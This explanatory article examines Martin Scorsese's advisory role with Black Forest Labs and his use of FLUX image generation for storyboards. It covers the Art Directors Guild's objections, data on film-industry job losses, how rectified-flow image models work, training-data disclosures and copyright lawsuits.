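Reports disagree about whether the pictures were for a real film. Blistein, in *Absolute Cinema?*, says Scorsese was storyboarding his next film, *What Happens at Night*, in which Leonardo DiCaprio and Jennifer Lawrence play a couple who travel to a small European town to adopt a baby. TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support* (2026) and The Daily Beast both say it is unclear whether he used AI on that film. The Daily Beast describes a medieval street in the video, while Dark Horizons' *Art Directors Are Not Happy With Scorsese* describes a snow-bound period film, but both could fit the same old town in winter.

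The film is most likely *What Happens at Night*, because the setting matches so well. Scorsese may still have used FLUX only a little. In his written statement he says only that he "recently tested this out on a scene", and he doesn't name the film. It isn't clear whether that scene is the one in the video, or whether his production designer and cinematographer ever worked from the pictures.

### Adviser, partner or investor?

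Scorsese became an adviser in 2025, and the public learned of it in June 2026. Complex's *Martin Scorsese Backs AI Startup After Using It for Storyboards* attributes the 2025 date to Black Forest Labs, and Blistein found the same date in The New York Times. Articles that seem to date his role to 2026 are describing the announcement.

There is no good evidence that Scorsese invested his own money in Black Forest Labs. The company's page about him, *Visual intelligence for cinema*, calls him an adviser and mentions no investment. The Times also called him a "partner", which could mean several things. The known financial link is his manager, Rick Yorn, who co-founded BroadLight Capital, one of the company's investors. TheWrap, citing the Times, reports that BroadLight introduced Scorsese to the company.

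So Scorsese is promoting a product in which his manager's firm has a stake, and neither he nor the company said in the announcement whether he receives a fee or shares. The film director Boots Riley claimed that the company "gave his family a gang of money", but he offered no evidence in the post quoted in ThePrint's *Art Directors Guild slams Martin Scorsese for joining AI startup as advisor* (2026).

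### Why Scorsese likes the tool

Scorsese uses FLUX mainly to communicate his ideas. He says he has drawn his own storyboards for 70 years and has always struggled to show a cast and crew what he sees in his head. FLUX, he says, lets him share it "more clearly and efficiently" with the production designer, the art designer and the cinematographer.

He also likes the tool's speed. "During the pre-production process, time costs money," he says in the statement, adding that the tool let his team move faster without losing quality or craft. In the video he says working things out early means "less wear and tear on the crew".

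These savings could affect artists differently depending on where they come from. If a clearer picture stops 100 people from standing around on set while the director explains a shot, the production saves money without taking work from the art department. But much of the cost of pre-production is pay for the people who plan the film, including its artists. If the production saves money by hiring an illustrator for two weeks instead of four, the illustrator loses two weeks' pay.

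Scorsese compares FLUX to the 3D cameras he used on *Hugo* and the software that made his actors look younger in *The Irishman*. He says cinema is only about 125 years old and film-makers have to be open to change. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks he has suddenly abandoned tradition. It is less reassuring about jobs, because the work on *The Irishman* took a large team of visual effects artists, whereas a few people at a laptop produced the wintry town.

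### The guild's three complaints

The guild replied on social media on 9 June with a statement headed "Mr. Scorsese, The Business is not in flux", a pun on the product's name. The Playlist's *Art Directors Guild Blasts Martin Scorsese For Embracing Job-Killing Generative AI* prints the full text. The statement contains three complaints, each of which would need a different remedy.

The guild says Scorsese is using FLUX for jobs that are "rightfully the jurisdiction" of its artists and designers. A union's jurisdiction is the work its contract reserves for its members, so the strength of this complaint depends partly on the guild's contract.

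The video helps explain why members took it personally. Scorsese describes a place, other people turn his description into a picture, and he reacts to it. Directors work with illustrators in much the same way, but the people making the picture in the video worked for a software company.

The best reply to the guild is that Scorsese often draws his own storyboards, so if FLUX replaced his drawings, no guild member lost a job on that scene. But his drawings are sketches, and FLUX made detailed pictures of what a town might look like. On a large film, that is usually the job of a concept artist, who paints places and objects before anyone builds them. Concept artists work under a production designer, who is responsible for the look of the whole film. FLUX may therefore have done less of the storyboard artist's job than the headlines implied, and more of the work of concept artists and production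 designers.

The guild objects that the tool depends on stolen work. It says a model can produce such pictures only by "ingesting large swaths of copyrighted work", which companies probably took from the internet without consent, credit or payment. The guild uses the word "likely" twice, so it does not claim to know what FLUX was trained on.

This complaint doesn't depend on anyone losing a job. A model trained on stolen pictures would wrong the artists who made them even if every guild member were fully employed. A company could resolve the complaint by licensing every picture in its training data, but its model would still compete with storyboard artists just as much.

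The guild calls the idea that AI could mimic or outshine its members' contributions "a betrayal of the collaborative nature of cinema". Scorsese gave this objection some support in the video, where he imagines making a film "in your private room, in a way", before passing it on to a crew of 50 or 100.

He is more generous in his written statement, where he says the pictures are for his team "to build on". By that account, the team still collaborates with him, but only after he has a detailed picture. A rough sketch of a street leaves the production designer to decide what the houses look like. A finished image already shows the houses, perhaps with details nobody thought about, because the software has to fill the whole frame.

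A 2024 study gives some support to the guild's worry that an early AI image can narrow what artists go on to suggest. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues asked 60 people to sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar after seeing an example. Those who used an AI image generator stuck more closely to the example than people who worked without help, and they produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas. However, the participants weren't film designers, and a director may want the team to stick to the AI image.

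### What a storyboard artist contributes

Many storyboards are crude, but even a crude drawing can contain most of the important decisions about a shot. A reader commenting on TheWrap's article thought the dispute was "a big nothing" because, in the reader's view, storyboards are usually little better than stick figures.

Suppose a script says only that a couple get off a train in the snow and find nobody waiting for them. The storyboard artist might start with a high, wide view of two small figures on an empty platform, so that the audience knows they are alone before they do. Or the artist might stay on the woman's face as she looks around and only then show the platform, so that the audience finds out when she does. The two versions tell the story differently, even if they use the same station, actors and weather.

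The choice also affects the budget. The wide view needs a whole platform and a lot of snow, while the close one may need only a wall and a snow machine. From storyboards, the production designer can see which parts of a set the camera will never show, and the stunt and effects teams can work out what to prepare.

The drawings also have to work as a sequence. If two people are talking and the camera crosses to their other side between shots, they can seem to face the same way. A good storyboard artist catches that on paper. Artists also draw arrows to show how the camera or the actors will move, which matters for shots like the *Goodfellas* nightclub shot because a single picture shows little of the effect.

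In *Reflections on Interviewing a Storyboard artist*, a student's former mentor, who is still a working storyboard artist, says storyboards determine camera movement, rhythm, emotional emphasis and even the characters' acting. He ranks the storyboard artist second only to the director in influence on a production's visual style. Many cinematographers and production designers would dispute that, at least for live-action films, but it is close to the truth for some films. George Miller developed *Mad Max: Fury Road* (2015) with a small group of artists who drew about 3,500 panels, which largely took the place of a conventional script.

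Scorsese can make these decisions himself, as he has for decades, and use FLUX only for the pictures. A less experienced director who works this way may get attractive images without anyone having planned the cuts between them. The production would save an artist's wages but might not discover the problem until it is on set, where fixing it costs far more.

### How the film industry reacted

Jezebel's *Martin Scorsese Promotes Generative AI for Storyboarding* (2026) called Scorsese probably the highest-profile film-maker so far to endorse the technology. James Cameron had already joined the board of Stability AI, another maker of image generators, and Darren Aronofsky, Steven Soderbergh and Paul Schrader had all used AI in some way. Scorsese's announcement caused particular dismay because he has spent much of his career defending cinema as an art and preserving old films.

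Newswav's *Martin Scorsese sparks backlash after partnering with AI company* quotes a post by Karla Ortiz, a concept artist, who wrote that Scorsese "throws every single storyboard artist he's ever worked with under the bus" and that the models were probably trained on those same artists' work. Samuel Deats, an animator and director who worked on Netflix's *Castlevania*, disputed the argument about speed. "It takes literally seconds for me to storyboard a shot," he wrote, so he saw no reason to use AI for it.

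Deats is right about rough panels, but Scorsese was asking for something closer to a painting, which takes an artist hours or days. Deats's point still matters because a storyboard may not need that much detail. If a sketch is enough to plan the shot, FLUX is saving time on detail the production didn't need.

Reel Takes, an Instagram film commentator quoted by PetaPixel, was more worried about Scorsese's endorsement than about the pictures, and said he must understand its potential impact. This seems the most serious worry about jobs, because although one director's test on one scene takes away very little work, a producer who wants to cut storyboards from a budget can now cite Scorsese's example.

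Scorsese also had defenders. The newsletter AIography stressed that he had used the tool for only one job on one scene. Sances (2026), in *Scorsese Embraces AI Storyboarding But Guilds Call It ‘Betrayal’ of Human Craft*, argued that cheaper and faster preparation could keep more productions viable in high-cost California, and thought the guild risked appearing to resist change rather than defend craft. If Sances is right about costs, AI could create some work for artists as well as remove it, but the article gives no example of a film that went ahead for this reason.

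Fennessey (2026), in *Can A.I. Complicate a Filmmaker’s Legacy?*, wishes nobody had invented the technology, but had already concluded that anyone who rejects every film made with some AI will soon find it almost impossible to enjoy new ones. Complex reports that Steven Spielberg had recently taken a middle position, accepting AI as a tool but not as "the final word on anything creative". Scorsese could say that he meets this standard because he judged every picture himself. The guild's members could reply that the standard protects only the director's judgment.

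Public opposition to AI may not help the guild's members much. A YouGov poll described in an article from Duke University found people far less willing to accept AI when it creates new characters and footage or replaces actors and other creative workers. But viewers can complain about a cloned voice like Wilder's because they hear it, while they never see a film's storyboards and most will not know who drew them.

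### An attempt to make peace

Scorsese's team responded to the guild's statement by arranging a private telephone call with the guild's president, Dina Lipton, according to Piwoński (2026) in *Martin Scorsese pod ostrzałem po słowach o AI*, a Polish article that relays a report by the gossip column Page Six. His representatives told Lipton that he had long had good relations with the people who work behind the scenes and did not mean to belittle their work. Scorsese did not answer the statement point by point in public.

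The call doesn't seem to have helped. Piwoński reports that the talks stalled and that a planned follow-up meeting never took place. People connected with the guild said members were angriest that Scorsese had chosen storyboards as his example, because storyboarding is one of the jobs they most fear losing to AI.

This account is second-hand and rests partly on unnamed sources, so the details may be wrong. If it is roughly right, the call probably failed because Scorsese's team offered reassurance about his respect for artists, while the guild's complaints were about work and stolen pictures. Nothing in the account suggests he offered to stop promoting FLUX, to hire a guild artist to work with it, or to ask Black Forest Labs about its training data.

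### How much work has the guild lost?

Sances reports that the guild's membership fell from 3,492 in 2022 to 2,966 in 2025, a loss of 526 people, or 15%. Sances cites no source, but the figures probably come from the membership reports that American unions file with the Department of Labor every year.

Membership is a poor measure of employment, because people often keep paying dues while they look for work. In the spring of 2024 the guild suspended a training programme for newcomers and told applicants that about three-quarters of its members were unemployed. It said it could not in good conscience encourage people to join the profession then. ThePrint blames this on AI but gives no source. The strikes by Hollywood's writers and actors had ended only about six months earlier, and production had not recovered.

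The fall in production was very large. FilmLA, which handles film permits in and around Los Angeles, counts "shoot days". A shoot day is one crew's permission to film at a location for all or part of a day.

| Year | Shoot days in the Los Angeles area | Art Directors Guild members |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36,792 | 3,492 |
| 2023 | 24,873 | – |
| 2024 | 23,480 | – |
| 2025 | 19,694 | 2,966 |

Shoot days fell by 46% in three years. The count leaves out work on sound stages and includes commercials, so it doesn't track the guild's work exactly. But The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that film industry employment in Los Angeles County had also dropped steeply, from about 142,000 to 100,000 in two years.

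About 70% of the fall in shoot days came between 2022 and 2023. The writers were on strike for almost five months of 2023 and the actors for almost four. Streaming companies were also ordering fewer series after years of spending heavily to attract subscribers. Image generators had been widely available only since the summer of 2022, and Black Forest Labs did not release its first FLUX model until August 2024. AI therefore can't explain much of the drop between 2022 and 2023.

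AI is harder to rule out as a cause of the later losses. Shoot days fell by another 16% in 2025, when image generators were much better and many more people in film were using them. But the decline that year had other causes, including the Los Angeles wildfires in January and the continuing move of productions to places with lower costs and larger tax breaks.

### Evidence that AI is replacing artists

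People in this dispute most often cite *Future Unscripted*, a study that the consultancy CVL Economics published in January 2024. Kaye (2026), in *Art Directors Guild Slams Martin Scorsese for “Turning His Back” on Artists*, cites it as evidence that the guild's members are at particular risk. CVL surveyed 300 entertainment executives and managers in late 2023. Three-quarters said generative AI had helped their division eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs. CVL predicted that generative AI would affect about 204,000 entertainment jobs over the next three years.

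The survey is useful because the respondents make hiring decisions and had little reason to exaggerate the harm to workers. But a manager who merged two jobs and one who closed a department would both have answered yes, so the three-quarters figure doesn't show how many people lost work. The 204,000 figure is a forecast, and it includes jobs that AI might change without eliminating. Unions and artists' groups, including the Animation Guild and the Concept Art Association, commissioned the study, which came out before FLUX existed.

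Britain's Society of Authors surveyed about 800 authors, translators and illustrators in January 2024, and 26% of the illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. About a third of British illustrators said the same in a survey by the Association of Illustrators a year later, and put their average loss at more than £9,000. People who have lost work are probably more likely to answer such a survey, and illustrators can't always tell whether a client left because of AI or for another reason, such as a lack of money. Most illustrators also work on books, magazines and advertising rather than films.

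The strongest evidence comes from a 2025 study of online freelancing by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, who examined more than a million job advertisements on a large platform from July 2021 to July 2023. After the main image generators came out, advertisements for image creation fell by about 17% compared with advertisements for work that AI could not easily do. A general downturn should have affected both kinds of work, so the gap is a reasonable estimate of AI's effect.

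That result makes it plausible that film artists are losing work too, but the percentage doesn't apply directly to them. Many of the freelance jobs were small, such as designing a logo for a stranger. A storyboard artist spends weeks with a director, revises constantly and usually works under a union contract. These differences should give film artists some protection, although the software has improved a great deal since 2023.

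### Separating AI from the fall in production

The amount of work for storyboard artists depends on how many productions there are and how much each one needs:

weeks of storyboard work = number of productions × average weeks per production

Suppose 100 productions each hire an artist for ten weeks, for a total of 1,000 weeks of work. A few years later there are only 70 productions, and each hires an artist for eight weeks, for a total of 560. Artists have lost 440 weeks, or 44% of their work. If the 70 productions had still hired artists for ten weeks each, the total would have been 700, so the fall in production accounts for 300 of the lost weeks and the shorter jobs for the other 140.

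AI's effect would mostly show up in those 140 weeks, but so would the effect of making cheaper films or more films with simple settings, which also need less drawing. The guild's membership figures don't show which cause is responsible, because they would fall whether productions disappeared or each one hired fewer artists. They also combine storyboard artists with set designers, scenic painters and several other crafts that AI may affect very differently.

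Government statistics don't show whether AI takes guild members' work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has no separate category for storyboard artists, and its figures for art directors include people who work in advertising and publishing.

The guild and the studios should be able to collect better data. Studios report union crew members' hours to the industry's pension and health plans, so the two sides could compare storyboard hours on similar films that did and did not use image generators. The comparison would still miss some of the harm. An artist might work the same number of weeks but spend them correcting AI pictures for lower pay. The records would also leave out beginners who never get a first job and artists whom a director would have called but didn't because he used FLUX instead.

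## How does an image model draw a storyboard, and whose work does it learn from?

FLUX makes a picture by starting from random noise and changing it in steps until it fits a written prompt. It learned to do this from an enormous collection of existing pictures. Black Forest Labs says it trained its latest generation, FLUX 3, on more than a billion images, but has not said whose they were. The Art Directors Guild therefore can't prove its claim that the work was "likely stolen", though the company hasn't shown the claim to be false. In the main American lawsuits over image models, courts have not yet decided whether training on artists' work without permission is lawful.

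### Compressing the picture

Working on every pixel would be slow, so FLUX uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture into fewer numbers and later rebuild it. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) set out much of the design at Stability AI in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, and most of them later worked on FLUX. Their autoencoder divides a picture's height and width by eight and stores 16 numbers at each remaining point. FLUX.1 also stores 16, according to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), its developer's paper on a version that can edit pictures.

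The software then groups the points into 2 × 2 blocks. Each block becomes a token, which here means a small patch of the picture (in voice cloning, it means a slice of speech).

| Form of the picture | Dimensions | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1,024 × 1,024, with 3 colour values each | 3,145,728 numbers |
| Compressed picture | 128 × 128, with 16 values each | 262,144 numbers |
| Tokens | 64 × 64 patches | 4,096 tokens of 64 numbers |

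The compressed picture has a twelfth as many numbers as the original. Compression loses some detail, which limits how good the finished picture can be. Esser and colleagues tried storing 4, 8 and 16 numbers at each point, and 16 gave the most faithful copies.

### Connecting words to the picture

FLUX.1 uses two existing networks, CLIP and T5, to convert a prompt into numbers (*Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing*, 2026). CLIP produces a summary of the whole prompt, while T5 produces separate numbers for each piece of it. A summary may capture a snowy railway station but omit which traveller wears the red coat. FLUX.2, the version in Scorsese's video, uses a much larger model that handles both text and images (TestingCatalog's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX.2 image models*).

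The text tokens and picture tokens go through a transformer together, the type of network behind most chatbots. An operation called attention lets each token use information from the others. The patch where a sleeve will appear can use the word "red", and neighbouring patches can end up the same shade.

The image model learns to connect words with images from the captions in its training data. Captions written by people usually name the main subject but leave out the background and composition, which a storyboard has to control. Esser and colleagues had another AI model write new captions for half of their images. The image model's success rate on a test of putting objects in the right places rose from 6.5% to 18%.

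### Turning noise into a picture

FLUX learns to remove noise by a method called rectified flow. During training, the software mixes a compressed picture with random noise, and the model has to work out how to undo the mixture. For each number in the picture, the formulas are:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

v = ε − x₀

- x₀ is the number in the original compressed picture.
- ε (epsilon) is a random number, the noise.
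- t is the share of noise, from 0 for the clean picture to 1 for pure noise.
- x_t is the resulting mixture.
- v is the velocity, or how fast the mixture changes as t increases.

Suppose x₀ = 0.8, ε = −0.4 and t = 0.5. The mixture is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.2, and the velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. The software recovers the clean picture by subtracting t times the velocity from the mixture: 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.8.

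This recovers the original exactly only because it uses the true velocity. The model has to estimate v from the noisy picture, the value of t and the caption. If it estimated −1.0 in this example, the result would be 0.7 instead of 0.8. Training adjusts the model to reduce the square of the error in v, here 0.2² = 0.04, across all the numbers in a picture and across very many pictures.

When someone asks for a new picture, there is no x₀ to recover. The software starts with pure noise, and at first many pictures could fit the prompt. The model's best estimate points towards their average. If only two pictures fit equally well, with values of 0.8 and −0.6 at the same point in the image, a single step from noise of −0.4 would land on their average, 0.1, which matches neither. Over a whole picture, this would look like a blur.

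The model avoids this by taking many small steps and estimating v again after each one, so the picture gradually settles on one possibility, −0.6 in the example. Different starting noise could have led to 0.8, which is why the same prompt can produce a different woman on a different platform each time.

Each step takes computing time, and Batifol and colleagues say that models of this kind typically need 50 to 250 runs of the network per picture. Distillation trains a model to reach a similar result in fewer steps, which saves time but can leave visible flaws in the picture. The ordinary version of a small model released in October takes 50 steps and the distilled version takes 16, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026).

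### Keeping two shots consistent

In the earlier example of the couple at the snowy station, the first panel is a wide view of the empty platform and the second is a close view of the woman's face. If the director writes a separate prompt for each panel, the second may show someone else in a different coat at a different station.

A reference image helps prevent this. In FLUX.1 Kontext, the autoencoder turns the first panel into tokens, and the software adds them to the tokens for the new picture. A label marks which tokens belong to which picture, so the model can copy the red of the coat without copying its position in the frame. The new panel still starts as noise, but at every step the model can use the clean reference as well as the prompt to update each patch.

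The model learned to do this from "millions of relational pairs", each made up of a reference picture and the desired result. Batifol and colleagues don't say where the pairs came from. They suggest using the model for storyboards and demonstrate it with a cartoon bird that sits in a bar with a beer, is joined by a companion, then goes to the cinema and the supermarket.

In the railway scene, the wide panel is a poor reference for the woman's face. Each token covers 16 × 16 pixels. If the woman is 96 pixels tall, her face is about 13 pixels high, shorter than one token, so the model has to make up most of the face in the close view. A detailed portrait of her, made first, would be a better reference for both panels.

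Newer versions make this easier. FLUX 3 Image Klein accepts up to ten reference images, so a director could supply separate images of the woman, her husband, their coats and the platform. The user can also draw boxes to show where people or objects should go.

Giving the model a reference image doesn't guarantee that the output will match it. Batifol and colleagues show an example in which a small change in wording made a woman's face noticeably less like the original. In another, they asked the model to move a cup of coffee to the left, and it added milk foam instead. A picture edited six times in a row had visible flaws. They also measured how much faces changed over a series of edits by comparing face vectors, much as engineers compare speaker vectors for voice clones. Faces changed more slowly with FLUX than with two rivals, though the researchers were testing their own company's product.

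The set is harder to keep consistent than the coat. A picture of one side of the station doesn't show the other side, so if the camera turns around, the model has to invent what is there. A second attempt may put the exit somewhere else. A production designer's floor plan prevents this because everyone works from the same layout.

Image models can also get composition wrong. Batifol and colleagues found that people who choose between pictures on preference alone tend to favour strong colours, blurred backgrounds and a prominent central subject. Training a model to win such comparisons may make it worse at showing two tiny people at the edge of an empty platform.

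### The newest version

Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3.1 Image on 3 December 2026. It makes a picture of about a million pixels in three seconds, and the company recommends it for storyboards and concept art (Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026)). A user can brush over part of a picture and describe a change, and everything outside that area stays the same, so an artist could remove a lamp from the platform without altering the woman beside it. This kind of editing doesn't solve the problem of drawing the next shot, where the whole picture has to change.

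The higher-quality mode costs three cents per picture at that size. The artists drew about 3,500 panels for *Mad Max: Fury Road*, and generating that many would cost $105. The real cost would be higher because someone would have to write the prompts and reject the failures.

FLUX 3.1 ranks 14 places above FLUX 3 Image in an independent ranking based on people's choices between pairs of pictures, and it beats Google's Nano Banana 2.1. These comparisons measure reasonably well how good single pictures look, but they don't test whether a character looks the same in a storyboard's twentieth panel as in its first.

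Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 can make video with sound, and the company says references keep characters consistent in sequences lasting several minutes (Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026)). A director could use it to preview the timing of a scene, which still panels only suggest.

### What Black Forest Labs has disclosed

California requires AI developers to describe their training data. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* says the FLUX models learned from a "proprietary mix" that includes data from private suppliers, paid contractors, users and other AI models, but it doesn't name any datasets. The company last revised the page on 9 June 2026, the day the guild published its statement.

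European law requires more detail. Developers must fill in a standard form, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) says this is partly so that copyright holders can exercise their rights. Black Forest Labs' *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers FLUX 3.

| Source of training data | Used? | Details given |
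|---|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Yes | One named example, Egocentric-100K |
| Data licensed by rights holders or their representatives | Yes | No names |
| Other private datasets | Yes | No names |
| Web crawling by or for the company | No | – |
| Users' prompts and images | Yes | Users could opt out |
| AI-made pictures and video | Yes | Mostly from earlier FLUX models |

The entry for "other private datasets" gives the guild the most support. The form defines these as data that nobody has commercially licensed from the rights holders. Black Forest Labs ticked "yes" and reported that the data included images. It says it had agreements with the suppliers and that the suppliers collected the data lawfully, but those agreements don't show that the artists agreed.

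The question about web crawling covers only crawling by the company or on its behalf, so the company's answer doesn't rule out that a supplier scraped artists' websites independently and sold it the results. Using pictures from earlier FLUX models creates a similar problem, because if FLUX.1 learned from unlicensed art, FLUX 3 learned from it indirectly.

None of this proves that FLUX learned from guild members' work. The private datasets could contain pictures that are out of copyright, or that people uploaded to a service whose terms allow resale. European law also lets companies copy material for data analysis unless the rights holder has opted out. On opt-outs, the company says only that its suppliers "implement a variety of measures".

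The AI Accountability Lab's *FLUX.3* (2026), an assessment by a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gave the summary a B for transparency and a C for usefulness. It marked the description of the private datasets as seriously incomplete. There is even less information about the version in Scorsese's video. The European Open Source AI Index found no data sheet for FLUX.2 [dev], the downloadable version.

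### What would count as evidence

The best evidence of whose work an image model learned from would be its training files, because an artist could search them for particular pictures. Companies rarely release these files unless a lawsuit forces them to.

An output that closely matches a particular picture is also strong evidence that the model trained on it, provided the user didn't upload that picture as a reference. But the lack of a match proves little, because a model can learn from a painting without producing a recognisable copy of it. Esser and colleagues, for example, removed duplicates from their training data to stop their model from reproducing pictures.

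A similar style is weaker evidence. Many artists paint misty European streets, and a model could learn that look from any of them.

The company's history makes the guild's suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it. Its staff includes former core members of Stability AI, according to *Out of the Black Forest*, and Stability AI's early models learned from pictures that others had found by crawling the web. Black Forest Labs says it began collecting its own data around 2024.

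Black Forest Labs now faces a lawsuit of its own, though over music. Poseidon Wave Media sued on 20 October 2026, alleging that Black Forest Labs copied 236 of its recordings and compositions from streaming services to train FLUX 3's video model. Poseidon used 34 prompts to ask for songs like particular tracks by its band, The American Dollar, and says the results closely resembled them, but it can't yet identify the source of the copies (PayAuthors' *Music company Poseidon Wave Media sues Black Forest Labs* (2026)). Black Forest Labs had not responded when that report appeared. The case won't reveal much about pictures unless the court also orders Black Forest Labs to hand over its image data.

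So FLUX probably learned from some artists' work without their permission, given the size of the collection and the company's answers on the European form. It is not known whether the collection includes guild members' work. "Stolen" also implies that the copying was illegal, which is a separate question.

A studio could also train a model on decades of its artists' work without stealing anything, because studios usually own the art that employees make for their films. Black Forest Labs, for example, lets companies license FLUX and train it further on their own images.

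### The main lawsuits over image models

American court cases about AI training mostly depend on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the type of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

| Case | What the court has decided | What it has not decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Andersen v. Stability AI*, California | The artists' main copyright claims can go ahead | Whether training was fair use |
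| *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, London | The model is not an infringing copy, but some outputs infringed trade marks | Whether training in Britain would be lawful |
| *Disney and Universal v. Midjourney*, California | How Midjourney must hand over its training data | Whether its training or its pictures infringe copyright |

A group of artists brought the Andersen case in 2023 against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, and later added Runway. The artists include Karla Ortiz, the concept artist who criticised Scorsese's announcement. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue (Barry Sookman (2024)). He found it plausible that the models contain the artists' works in some form, so that distributing a model could amount to distributing the works. He left the final answer until both sides had gathered evidence, according to JIPEL,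 a law journal at New York University.

The trial was due to begin in September 2026, but Judge Orrick has moved the hearing that could decide the main questions to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

Getty, a photo agency, had less success in Britain. During the trial, it dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court rejected its argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, since the model doesn't store Getty's photographs. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal that point. Getty did win a limited trade mark claim because some outputs included its watermark. Mills (2026) stresses in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* that the developer can't pass this liability on to its users.

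The Munich regional court has since taken a different view of what a model contains. In a 2026 case about the music generator Suno, it ruled that a model copies a song if people can get the song back out of it. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an imperfect copy (The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026)). German courts may matter more to Black Forest Labs than British ones because the company is based in Freiburg, Germany. To rely on this ruling, an artist would still have to get a recognisable copy of their work out of FLUX.

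The Midjourney case may produce the best evidence about how an image model learns. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, citing AI pictures of characters such as Darth Vader, and Warner Bros. later filed a similar suit. In September 2026, a judge approved a plan for Midjourney to copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026)). Midjourney has tried to limit the claim that it is responsible for what its users do (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*).

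Two American rulings from 2025 on books suggest how judges may approach pictures. Both judges found that training the text models in their cases was fair use, but they disagreed about competition. The judge in the Anthropic case didn't think new, non-infringing AI writing counted as harm to the authors' market. The judge in the Meta case thought it could, although the authors hadn't proved it (Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*). The Meta judge's reasoning is much better for storyboard artists because their greater fear is that AI will replace them, not that it will copy their work.

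How a company got its copies matters too. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026 (Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*). If Black Forest Labs' suppliers took pictures from pirate sites, the company could face similar claims even if training is fair use.

### What this means for a director

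The three main cases are against companies that make or distribute image models, not people who use them, so a director who uses FLUX is unlikely to be sued over its training data. The more realistic risk is being sued over a picture that closely copies a protected character or a particular work of art. American copyright law doesn't require copying to be deliberate, so not recognising the original is no defence.

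The risk is small while a storyboard stays within the production, because few outsiders see it. It grows if the design reaches the screen. For example, if FLUX produces a distinctive clock tower that closely copies another artist's painting, and the crew builds it, the film will contain the copy. A production designer can remove most of this risk by using the AI picture only as a starting point and redesigning the tower.

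Copying only a general style is legally safer, since copyright protects particular works rather than a way of painting. Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt also rely on this distinction in a suit by EVOX, which accuses them of using about 104,000 of its car photographs. They say their outputs share only a photographic "look" with the originals (PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026)).

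Reference images need separate care because uploading another artist's concept painting makes a copy of it, and the director can't blame the model's developer for choosing it.

### Who owns an AI-made storyboard?

In the United States, nobody owns the copyright in a picture made entirely by AI. The Copyright Office refuses to register such works because copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged the refusal after the Office rejected a picture whose only named author was his software. He lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in March 2026, as Mills reports.

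Writing a prompt usually isn't enough to make someone the author of the resulting image. In a 2025 report, the Copyright Office said that prompts alone don't currently give users enough control over the result, even if they revise the prompts many times. So if Scorsese describes a wintry town and FLUX generates the picture, he probably doesn't own the copyright in it, however clearly he imagined the town.

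He would have a better claim if he started with one of his own sketches. Copyright protects his drawing, including the parts still visible in the finished picture. The Office may also protect human changes to an AI picture, or a creative arrangement of several pictures. *Zarya of the Dawn* is a comic with images made by Midjourney. In 2023 the Office protected its text and the arrangement of its words and pictures, but not the individual images.

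A storyboard is also a sequence, so the same approach could protect a director's choice and order of shots while leaving each AI-made panel free for others to copy. The finished film would still have copyright, because people write, act, shoot and edit it. But if the studio used an unprotected AI picture of the town instead of a guild artist's painting that it owned, it couldn't stop others from printing that picture on a poster or in a book of concept art.

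## What do union contracts and Netflix's own rules require?

If a contract with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA covered *Wonka's The Golden Ticket*, the production needed written consent from Gene Wilder's estate and had to negotiate a fee for his voice. It isn't publicly known whether one did. The film crews' contract limits how employers can use AI, but it doesn't stop a director from making his own storyboards. Netflix's rules for its producers clearly cover the recreated voice, though Netflix can approve exceptions.

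### Which contract covers a game-show narrator?

SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 actors, announcers, hosts and other performers. It has one main contract for films and scripted drama and another, the Network Television Code, for most other television. Stand-In Central's *A Look at SAG-AFTRA's Tentative Network Television Code from a Stand-In Perspective* (2025) traces the two contracts to the 2012 merger of two unions, each of which brought its own.

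Netflix's 2022 agreement with SAG-AFTRA doesn't cover the Wilder recreation because, according to the union, it applied only to "scripted, dramatic" series and films. Netflix also agreed that year to conduct future bargaining through the AMPTP, the alliance that negotiates for the big studios.

The Code fits much better. SAG-AFTRA's *Referendum Booklet* lists reality and game shows among the programmes the Code covers, and the Code's AI clauses apply to hosts and announcers as well as actors. Since 2025, producers of high-budget entertainment shows for subscription streaming services have also had to pay at least the Code's minimum rates, even if the shows aren't dramas (Lewis (2025), in *SAG-AFTRA National Board Overwhelmingly Approves Network Television Code Deal With Producers*).

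But a union contract binds only the companies that sign it. Neither Netflix nor Eureka, which made the series, is among the companies that signed the Code's AI terms in 2024, though either could have signed separately, perhaps through a company set up for this one show. Eureka also filmed in Australia, where an American union contract doesn't apply automatically.

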